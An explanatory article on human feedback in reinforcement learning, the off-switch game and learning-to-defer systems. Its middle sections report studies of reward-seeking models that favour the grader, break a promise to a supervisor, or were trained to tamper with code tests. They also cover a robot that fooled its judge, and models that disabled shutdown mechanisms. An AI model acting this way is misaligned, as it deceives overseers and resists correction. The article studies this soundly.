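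In COACH, the person acts as the critic. Praise makes the recent action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. In TAMER, weak praise can lead the learner to abandon a correct action, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed with a small wheeled robot. They rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and then for moving forward near a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

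Suppose TAMER predicts an approval of 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A reward of 1 for staying is lower than predicted, so the prediction for staying drops. Once it falls below 3, the robot moves. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

COACH learned all five behaviours in the robot study, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed to learn the two that built on earlier training. One of the researchers did all the training and used techniques that COACH was designed to exploit, so ordinary users might see a smaller difference.

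The advantage also fits the dog experiment only loosely. It predicts a score near 0 for a dog that repeats its usual detour and the harshest score for a dog that slips from the best route to the detour. People instead gave averages of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively, which did not differ significantly. They may have expected the first dog to improve and marked it down when it didn't. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later found that COACH can learn poor behaviour even when the feedback does represent the advantage. The paper also proved that a modified version converges under this and two other interpretations of feedback.

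### From comparisons to reward-seeking

Scores are hard to give consistently, and it is often easier to say which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips and trained a reward model on their choices. The model gives each clip a total reward, $R$, and predicts the choice from the difference:

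$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

If clip A has a reward of 3 and clip B a reward of 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. If someone chooses B, training raises B's reward and lowers A's. The learner then practises to earn as much predicted reward as possible.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, and developers later used the same basic method to train chatbots. OpenAI's account of the work also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked to the person judging as if it was grasping it.

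Developers also train language models on tasks with automatic graders, such as programs that test code. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims to satisfy the grader will behave the same as one that aims to do what its developers intended. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

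Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If the first copy then uses double marks and the second uses single ones, the copies are following the grader's preference rather than the leaders'. The documents never described how an AI model behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.

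To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leaders. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that did not include safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, leaders or an invented European law. The models' choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the later models had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

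In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise after training on each set of documents.

| Training stage | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to lie. Learning the opposite, that the grader rewards honesty, had the large effect. The model then mostly kept the promise, even though, according to the documents, the leaders wanted the job finished.

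The upward trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training that rewards cheating seems to have a similar effect. Reinforcement learning that taught another model, gpt-oss-120b, to tamper with code tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

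These measurements don't show why a model follows the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval so that its developers won't change some other goal it has. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

### Learning while someone presses the stop button

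Stopping a learner can also teach it something nobody intended. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside before it earns anything. The robot may learn to stay inside, although its owner would rather it fetched boxes. A more capable robot might learn to disable its stop button.

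A learner is *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't change what it eventually learns to do. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends this idea to groups of learners. It explains that a learner should learn how its environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy, much like a takeover. Whether the learner then ignores it depends on how the critic updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, move the old estimate towards different targets:

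$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. Q-learning uses the best action available in $s'$, even if the robot does something else next. Sarsa uses $a_{\text{next}}$, the action that follows, which may be a forced stop.

Suppose γ is 0.9, walking outside earns 0, and the task ends after one box. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced stop is worth 0. Q-learning values the walk outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than the 0.6 for sorting. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, including the forced stops, and gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot stays inside. Sarsa's estimate accurately forecasts what the robot will earn if the interruptions continue, but the problem is that a robot acting on this forecast avoids them.

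Orseau and Armstrong fix this by replacing the forced action in Sarsa's target with one drawn from the robot's own policy. Under that policy, the robot would carry the box when outside, so the value of the walk returns to about 0.9. HIL-SERL's critic, described earlier, also uses the policy's own next action when a person has taken over.

The proof has demanding conditions. The learner must be able to get from any state to any other, which means it can't break itself, and it must keep trying every action in every state. The button must also fail occasionally, because otherwise the robot might never find out what happens when it carries on. The chance of failure can shrink over time. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits to a state and 99% after 10,000, which few people would accept for a robot near a staircase.

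Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can be made safe in this way. These methods include COACH and most of those used for reinforcement learning on language models. Language models can also learn about off switches from text, before anyone interrupts them. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that several models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to interfere.

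### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility makes a learner disregard the button. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have a reason to want the button to work. In their game, a robot has an action in mind and three options. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. The argument for waiting rests on five premises:

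1. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person.
2. The robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for the person.
3. The person can tell, and allows the action only if it is better than switching the robot off.
4. The robot knows that the person decides in this way, so it treats the decision as information about what is best.
5. Waiting costs nothing, and the robot has no other way to find out more.

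If all five hold, the robot's best option is always to wait, because the person will block the action if it would do harm and allow it otherwise.

Suppose a robot's proposed action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, on average, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect judge allows the action only when it is good, so asking first is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. If the judge makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, the person gets the +10 in only 80% of the good cases and the −20 in 20% of the bad ones. Asking is then worth 4.8 − 1.6, or 3.2.

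| Chance that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Ask a perfect judge | Ask a judge who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

When the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it does better by acting than by asking the imperfect judge. With these payoffs, it would switch from asking to acting when it is about 89% sure. At 95%, it would still ask a judge who erred less than about 9.5% of the time.

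Sometimes ignoring the person is the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also worked out the general case in which the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Δ is how much better waiting is than the best alternative. The robot's estimate of the action's value $U$ has mean μ and variance σ², and $\pi^H$ is the probability that the person allows the action. $C$ is the event that the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions closely follow the action's true value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

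A designer could make the robot ask more often by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and artificially adding uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot too certain to defer and one too uncertain to be of much use.

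### Objections to assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share a goal but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer the goal from what the person does, as Javdani and colleagues' robot arm inferred which cup the user wanted. The machine in an assistance game doesn't pursue a reward from a grader, so in principle it avoids the problem that Højmark and colleagues measured. Critics doubt that the game's premises would hold for a real machine.

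One objection is that the robot defers less as it learns. The more evidence it has about the person's wishes, the less it gains by asking, and eventually it may override a person whose judgment is imperfect. Defenders can answer that a robot with well-founded confidence serves the person better by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knows exactly what the person wants may not know some fact about the world that the person knows, which would be a reason to keep the off switch.

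But a robot's confidence can be misplaced. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that a robot can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command when its model of what people might want is wrong. The robot arm that knew about two cups but not the spoon had a similar fault, because it became almost certain of the wrong goal. A robot that is certain of the wrong goal would treat "stop" as the user's mistake. Carey suggests making shutdown depend on one small component that engineers can verify, so that it still works when the robot's model of what people might want is wrong.

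Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn might disable the switch, gather information elsewhere and decide for itself. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that when the person and the robot each know things the other doesn't, even a robot helping a perfectly rational person may sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two communicate a limited amount can even make the robot defer less.

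A practical objection to assistance games is that they are very hard to solve, and for years researchers studied them only in tiny environments. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger one, in which an assistant helps a person build structures in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the person has. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, then plans with those predictions. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning, and it significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. The experiment shows that a machine can be useful while it is still unsure of the goal, but it did not test whether the assistant would let someone switch it off.

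## How does a system choose which cases to pass to a person?

The robot in the off-switch game chooses whether to ask a person about a single action. A program that reads chest X-rays makes a similar choice for every image, either giving its own answer or deferring to a radiologist. Deferring every image saves no work, so the benefit depends on which images the program passes on.

### Deferring when the model is unsure

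The simplest rule is to pass a case to a person when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, and otherwise let the model answer. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer. If it assigns 0.93 to a healthy lung and 0.07 to a collapsed lung, its confidence is 0.93. Researchers call this rule *selective prediction*. The idea goes back at least to 1957, when C. K. Chow studied character-recognition systems that could decline to answer.

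The threshold often depends on how many cases people can handle. Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage, meaning the model decides nine in ten images and passes the rest to a person. The designer runs the model on images that weren't used to train it, then sets the threshold at the confidence level that 10% of those images fall below.

This rule ignores how well the person would do on each case. Some images are so blurred that a radiologist would do no better than the model, so asking about them wastes time. On others the model is fairly confident, but a radiologist would almost certainly be right. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced *learning to defer*, which takes the person's strengths and weaknesses into account. The system learns from past cases that include both the person's answers and the correct ones, so it can estimate where the person tends to be right.

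### Comparing the person with the model

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard objective, which is to make as few mistakes as possible whoever decides. With a cost for asking, it becomes:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r)\,\mathbf{1}[h \neq y] + r\,(\mathbf{1}[m \neq y] + c)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $h$ is the model's answer and $m$ is the person's. The deferral decision $r$ is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if it doesn't. Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $c$ is the penalty for asking the person, measured in mistakes. A penalty of 0.05 means the designer would accept one extra mistake to avoid 20 consultations.

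For a given case $x$, deciding by machine has an expected loss of 1 minus the model's chance of being right. Deferring has an expected loss of 1 minus the person's chance, plus $c$. The best rule is therefore to defer when

$$P(m = y \mid x) - c \;>\; \max_k P(y = k \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the probability the model gives its most likely answer, which is its chance of being right if its probabilities are accurate. The table applies this rule, with a cost of 0.05, to three invented X-rays and compares it with a confidence threshold of 0.75.

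| X-ray | Model's chance | Person's chance | Person's chance minus cost | Best rule | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and typical | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Machine | Machine |
| Badly blurred | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 | Machine | Person |
| Sharp but unusual | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.93 | Person | Machine |

Only the unusual image is worth asking the radiologist about, but the threshold sends the blurred one instead. A person can also have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history, and so may do better than even a model that makes perfect use of the image.

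### A thousand cases

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard.

| Who decides | Easy cases right (of 800) | Hard cases right (of 200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 780 | 120 | 900 (90%) |
| Person alone | 690 | 160 | 850 (85%) |
| Model for easy cases, person for hard ones | 780 | 160 | 940 (94%) |

Deferring the hard cases makes the person and the model more accurate together than either is alone, because the person is better than the model on those cases despite being worse overall. If the hospital deferred 200 images at random instead, the model would be expected to get 720 right and the person 170, for an accuracy of 89%, which is worse than the model alone.

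The 200 consultations prevent 40 mistakes, or one for every five consultations. Deferral is worthwhile if preventing one mistake justifies five consultations.

Now suppose the radiologist has time for only 100 cases, and there are two kinds of hard images. On 100 blurred images, the model gets 58 right and the person 62. On 100 unusual ones, the model gets 62 right and the person 98. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy, a confidence rule defers the blurred images, where the model does slightly worse, and the total correct is 780 + 62 + 62 = 904. A rule that also predicts the person's accuracy defers the unusual images, and the total is 780 + 58 + 98 = 936.

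These totals hold only if the person stays as accurate on deferred cases as in the records used for training. If the person's accuracy on the 200 hard cases falls from 80% to 60%, they get only 120 right, and the total drops back to 900, with no gain.

### Why training needs a substitute objective

The best rule is easy to write down but hard to train directly. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces its loss. The deferral objective counts mistakes, and that count usually stays the same after a tiny adjustment because the highest-scoring answer almost never changes. The count therefore doesn't show which direction would reduce the loss.

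A *surrogate loss* is a smooth substitute that does change with every small adjustment. The difficulty is finding one that leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treated "defer" as one more answer that the network could give. The network produces a score for each diagnosis and one for deferral, and converts them into shares $q$ that add up to 1. The loss for each training case is

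$$\phi = -\log q_y - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

Lowering this loss raises the share of the correct diagnosis. It raises the share for deferral only if the person got that case right.

Suppose 70% of X-rays with a certain appearance show a collapsed lung and 30% don't, and the person is right about 80% of them. On average, the loss gives a weight of 0.7 to answering "collapsed lung", 0.3 to answering "no collapsed lung" and 0.8 to passing the case to the person. The loss is lowest when the network's shares for the three options are in the same proportions, so each share is the option's weight divided by the sum of the weights, 1.8.

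| Option | Weight | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| No collapsed lung | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Defer | 0.8 | 0.44 |

Deferral has the largest share, so the system defers. The best rule would also defer if asking had no cost. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) accounts for a cost of asking by giving the deferral term less weight.

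Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is *consistent*, meaning that minimizing it gives the best deferral decisions. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any rule. Mao, Mohri and Zhong note in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) that several widely used surrogate losses lack a further guarantee for restricted networks. Even if some settings of such a network would make no mistakes, minimizing the surrogate might not find them.

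Adding more people can also distort training. With four radiologists who are each right 80% of the time, the weights in the example add up to 4.2. The share for a collapsed lung falls to 0.17 and each radiologist's share is 0.19, so the right decision depends on a much smaller gap. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loss also multiplies the size of each adjustment by one plus the number of experts who were right. A case that all four radiologists get right therefore counts five times as much as one they all get wrong, although the model's own answer matters most when no radiologist can help.

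Rewarding only the highest-scoring correct expert avoids the multiplication but pushes down the scores of the other correct experts. The system can therefore pass over a specialist in rare conditions if a generalist starts with a slightly higher score. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues instead give the network a separate output for each expert, which predicts only whether that expert will be right. On a set of clothing images, this method did better than the shared loss in all 36 matched comparisons.

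### When deferral changes the person's accuracy

The training data usually record how well people did on an ordinary mix of cases. Once the system is in use, people see only the cases it passes to them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes how well they do.

One study first examined which cases three common methods defer to a person. One method used a confidence threshold, another compared the model's confidence with a prediction of the person's errors, and the third used a surrogate loss. On a set of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

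Over-deferring a rare class isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model has seen few examples and may well need help with it. It can also give the person a more even mix of cases than the full set. If collapsed lungs were as rare in use as in training, 1,000 images would include 32 of them, and the 100 images deferred to the person would include 12 to 15.

The cases passed to a person come mostly from one class when that class is rare in training but common in use. Pesenti and colleagues created this situation by removing examples of one class from the training data. With photographs of galaxies, that class's share of the images deferred by the surrogate method rose from 51% to 90%. The share changed similarly with the confidence threshold, and rose from 46% to 67% with the method that predicted human errors. With abusive tweets, it rose from about half to at least 90% with all three methods.

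The researchers then recruited 300 people online and excluded those who had repeatedly switched away from the experiment, which left 226. Each person classified 150 deferred galaxy images as "smooth" or "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth galaxies. Participants did not find out whether their answers were right.

People were less accurate on whichever class they saw most often. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% in the balanced group but 62% in the group that saw mostly smooth ones. The group that rarely saw smooth galaxies scored 79% on them, which was not significantly different from the balanced group.

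Across all images, average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% and 66% in the lopsided groups. The test for an overall difference between groups found nothing significant, probably because it weighted both classes equally, so better results on the rare class offset worse results on the common one. A hospital would care about total mistakes, and most of its cases would come from the common class. In the thousand-case example, a ten-point fall in the person's accuracy on hard cases would reduce the number of correct decisions from 940 to 920 and halve the benefit of deferral.

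Pesenti and colleagues explain the result with the *test-taker's effect*. Students who have answered "B" five times in a row often doubt themselves because they expect the right answers to be mixed. They may change a correct answer to break the run. Someone who has called 12 galaxies smooth may likewise call the next one non-smooth because another smooth galaxy seems unlikely.

This is the opposite of the *prevalence effect*, in which people searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage, tend to miss it. That effect would have lowered accuracy on the rare class. The participants' expectations may explain the difference. They had seen six examples of each kind of galaxy and had no reason to think that one would be much more common. Airport screeners know that weapons are rare, and radiologists know that collapsed lungs are rare on X-rays, so they may not respond to a lopsided stream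 in the same way.

To check their explanation, the researchers looked at the moments when people switched from one answer to the other. In the lopsided groups, each additional identical answer before a switch lowered the odds that the switch was right by about 5% to 8%. The balanced group showed no such decline.

Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. In the mostly smooth group, people would have labelled about 13 of the 15 non-smooth galaxies correctly and called about 51 of the 135 smooth ones non-smooth, so only a fifth of their "non-smooth" answers would have been right. Long runs of one answer in this group are mostly runs of "smooth", so they usually end with a switch to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong. The lower accuracy on the common class is better evidence for the test-taker's effect than the timing of the switches, which the researchers treat as exploratory.

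Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix of cases they receive may be uneven, which could help if the explanation is right. They also suggest building the effect into the deferral rule, so that the system predicts how accurate the person will be on the mix of cases it is about to send them. They haven't yet tested either remedy.

### People who tire, change or go off shift

A person's accuracy can also change even when the mix of cases stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases the radiologists correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. An ordinary deferral rule doesn't account for this kind of change because it uses one average for the whole day.

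Suppose the model gets 60% of hard cases right, while the person gets 85% right in the morning and 50% in the afternoon. With 100 hard cases in each half of the day, passing all of them to the person gives 135 right answers. Passing only the morning cases to the person gives 145, with 85 from the person and 60 from the model.

Mou and colleagues built a system whose estimate of the person's chance of being right changes over time. A *recurrent network*, which carries information forward from one case to the next, combines the current image with a record of whether the person's latest checked answer was right. The system passes the person fewer cases as they tire and more as they recover.

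The test used photographs of everyday objects and simulated people whose accuracy varied like that of three real annotators. Using the annotators' actual answers instead gave similar gains.

| Annotator | Accuracy, ordinary deferral | Accuracy, time-aware deferral | Gain with real answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 |

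The gain for annotator 54 could be due to chance, because each annotator gave only 200 real answers. Withholding all feedback about the person's answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Feedback mattered more when the person didn't follow that pattern.

The system also showed a benefit on chest X-rays, but the radiologist was simulated, and the researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. No clinicians worked with the system. Mou and colleagues warn that its records of each person's accuracy could let an employer monitor individual workers.

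The system learns how well the person is performing only from the cases it passes on. If it stops deferring because the person seems tired, it may never detect that they have recovered. One solution is to defer a case now and then to check.

Dang and colleagues studied a broader version of this problem, in which the available experts and their reliability change over time, and the system learns only whether the answer it used was right. Their method considers only the experts available at that moment and sometimes chooses an option at random to gather information. They measure *regret*, which is how much more the system loses than the best fixed rule would have lost. Under certain assumptions, the expected regret after $T$ cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. If the number of cases rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, this limit grows a hundredfold, so the limit on average regret per case falls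 to a tenth of its earlier value.

But the random choices include diagnoses as well as experts. If a system had two possible diagnoses and one available doctor, and chose at random among these three options 6% of the time, 4% of patients would get a randomly chosen diagnosis. A hospital could hardly accept random diagnoses, although it could accept occasional extra referrals to the doctor.

When a new expert joins, the system has no record of their strengths. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) trained a network to summarize a person's habits from a few past decisions and predict where they would be right. In the hardest version of one test, the network had only 20 labelled examples per expert. All ten experts were artificial, and on the simpler image sets each was always right on eight of ten categories and always wrong on the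 other two. Real people's strengths are less tidy and probably take more examples to learn.

Sometimes the system is new and has no data. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies question-answering systems that begin by asking an expert. Such a system represents each question as a point in space, with similar questions close together. If the expert has given the same answer to several questions, the system reuses that answer for any new question in the region between them. It asks the expert about any question outside these regions, which grow with each answer.

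This cautious version never makes a mistake if the expert is always right and the questions with a given answer form a single region without dents or holes. But when each question is represented by hundreds of coordinates, as is common for text, the regions grow far too slowly to be useful. The researchers therefore added an adjustable threshold that lets the system guess more often, at the risk of some errors.

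A system can also choose what extra information to give the person with the case. The method in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds up the expected errors and fees for every combination of expert and extra information, and chooses the one with the lowest total. Suppose a specialist is wrong 10% of the time and charges 0.08, for a total of 0.18, while a general doctor is wrong 25% of the time and charges 0.02, for a total of 0.27. If a scan with a fee of 0.03 reduces the general doctor's errors to 10%, that doctor's total falls to 0.15, and the general doctor with the scan becomes the best choice.

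Giving the person more information doesn't always help. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues (2022) in which showing people the model's prediction for a deferred case moved their judgement closer to that prediction.

### Checking by schedule

A system that decides case by case whether to defer to a person relies on its estimates of its own accuracy and the person's. A regulator may not trust those estimates in a new system, and can instead require people to check every case at first and fewer later. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health software that prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

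ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

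ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs on some details. It describes one doctor approving each prescription in stage 1, daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly samples in stage 3. In both accounts, the checks loosen from prior approval to later review and then to sampling. An earlier Utah pilot for prescription renewals has a similar design. Doctors review the software's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

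Under the acne schedule, how much a case is checked depends mainly on when the patient joins, not on how hard the case is. Someone with a more puzzling rash might not get a doctor's approval in stage 3, even though a patient with ordinary acne does in stage 1. This risk is lower because the software can choose only from approved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne, and because patients can message a doctor at any time.

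The schedule isn't entirely fixed either, because moving to the next stage requires at least 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but 100 patients are too few to reveal rare harms. If a treatment seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no serious harm among the first 100. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because doctors who see the software's recommendation may accept a mistake they wouldn't have made themselves.

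The pilot runs for a year. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the permission is not an endorsement of the technology.

Deferral can prevent mistakes, but it misses some that people could find afterwards by reviewing a random sample of the cases the system didn't defer. In the thousand-case example, the model gets 20 of the 800 easy cases wrong, and no person sees them because the system doesn't defer them. A random 10% check of those 800 cases would find about two of the 20 mistakes, if the reviewers recognized them. Most of the mistakes would remain uncorrected, but repeating the check over several months would show roughly how often the model is wrong on cases it doesn't defer.

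## Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Deferral gives each case to either a machine or a person. In many other systems, the AI proposes an answer and the person makes the final decision. The person can benefit from the AI's strengths, but can also overrule it when it is right. On average, such pairs do better than the person alone (augmentation), but they don't do better than the better of the two working alone (which would be synergy).

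### What 420 papers show

Much of the evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pools the results of many experiments. AI agents did almost all the work. The search started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent then followed citations to and from every paper that passed the full review, which produced 15,495 records. Another agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. A third looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from them.

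The researchers included only peer-reviewed experiments, published in English, that measured how well people did a task alone and with generative AI. They excluded studies of simple predictive models and studies that only asked people what the AI was like to work with.

The experiments measured very different things, such as accuracy, speed and creative quality. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

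$$g = J \times \frac{M_{\text{pair}} - M_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

Here $M_{\text{pair}}$ is the average score of people with AI, $M_{\text{baseline}}$ is the average they have to beat, and $s$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. $J$ is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples. If people alone average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 65.3, then $g$ is about 0.53.

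| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| g against the person alone | 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| g against the better of the two | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. A g of −0.35 means the average pair beats only about 36% of the scores of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The two analyses have almost no studies in common, so the newer one is close to an independent repeat of the older.

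The two 2026 figures come from different sets of experiments, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, while 451 compared people with and without AI. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well, which would make synergy look rarer than it is.

Picking the better performer after seeing the scores also biases the comparison. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will still put one slightly ahead in any experiment, and the pair then has to beat a score raised by chance. But if each average comes from 50 independent measurements, this bias lowers g by at most about 0.08, which is too little to explain a g of −0.35.

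Removing experiments with unusual results moved the synergy figure closer to zero, to −0.20, which is still significantly negative, and lowered the augmentation figure to 0.45. Smaller experiments tended to show larger augmentation. This can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished, although a standard check for missing studies found none.

Vaccaro and colleagues also estimate that over 90% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

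The AI agents may have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent built on another company's model checked a further 30. The auditing agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These audits are small, so they could have missed errors. If one paper in ten contained an error, a sample of 30 would include none of those papers about 4% of the time.

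### When the person is stronger

The average combines gains and losses. In the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together beat the better of the two when the person was better alone (a synergy of +0.46), but did worse than the better of the two when the AI was better alone (−0.54). They illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

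| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for overruling the AI.

In both analyses, people still gained more over working alone when the AI was the better of the two. A person working with a strong AI can therefore do much better than they would alone, but much worse than the AI would by itself.

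Synergy also depended on the type of task. In the 2024 analysis, it was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The positive figure could be due to chance, but the difference between the two was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work often includes routine parts that the AI can do while the person supplies the ideas.

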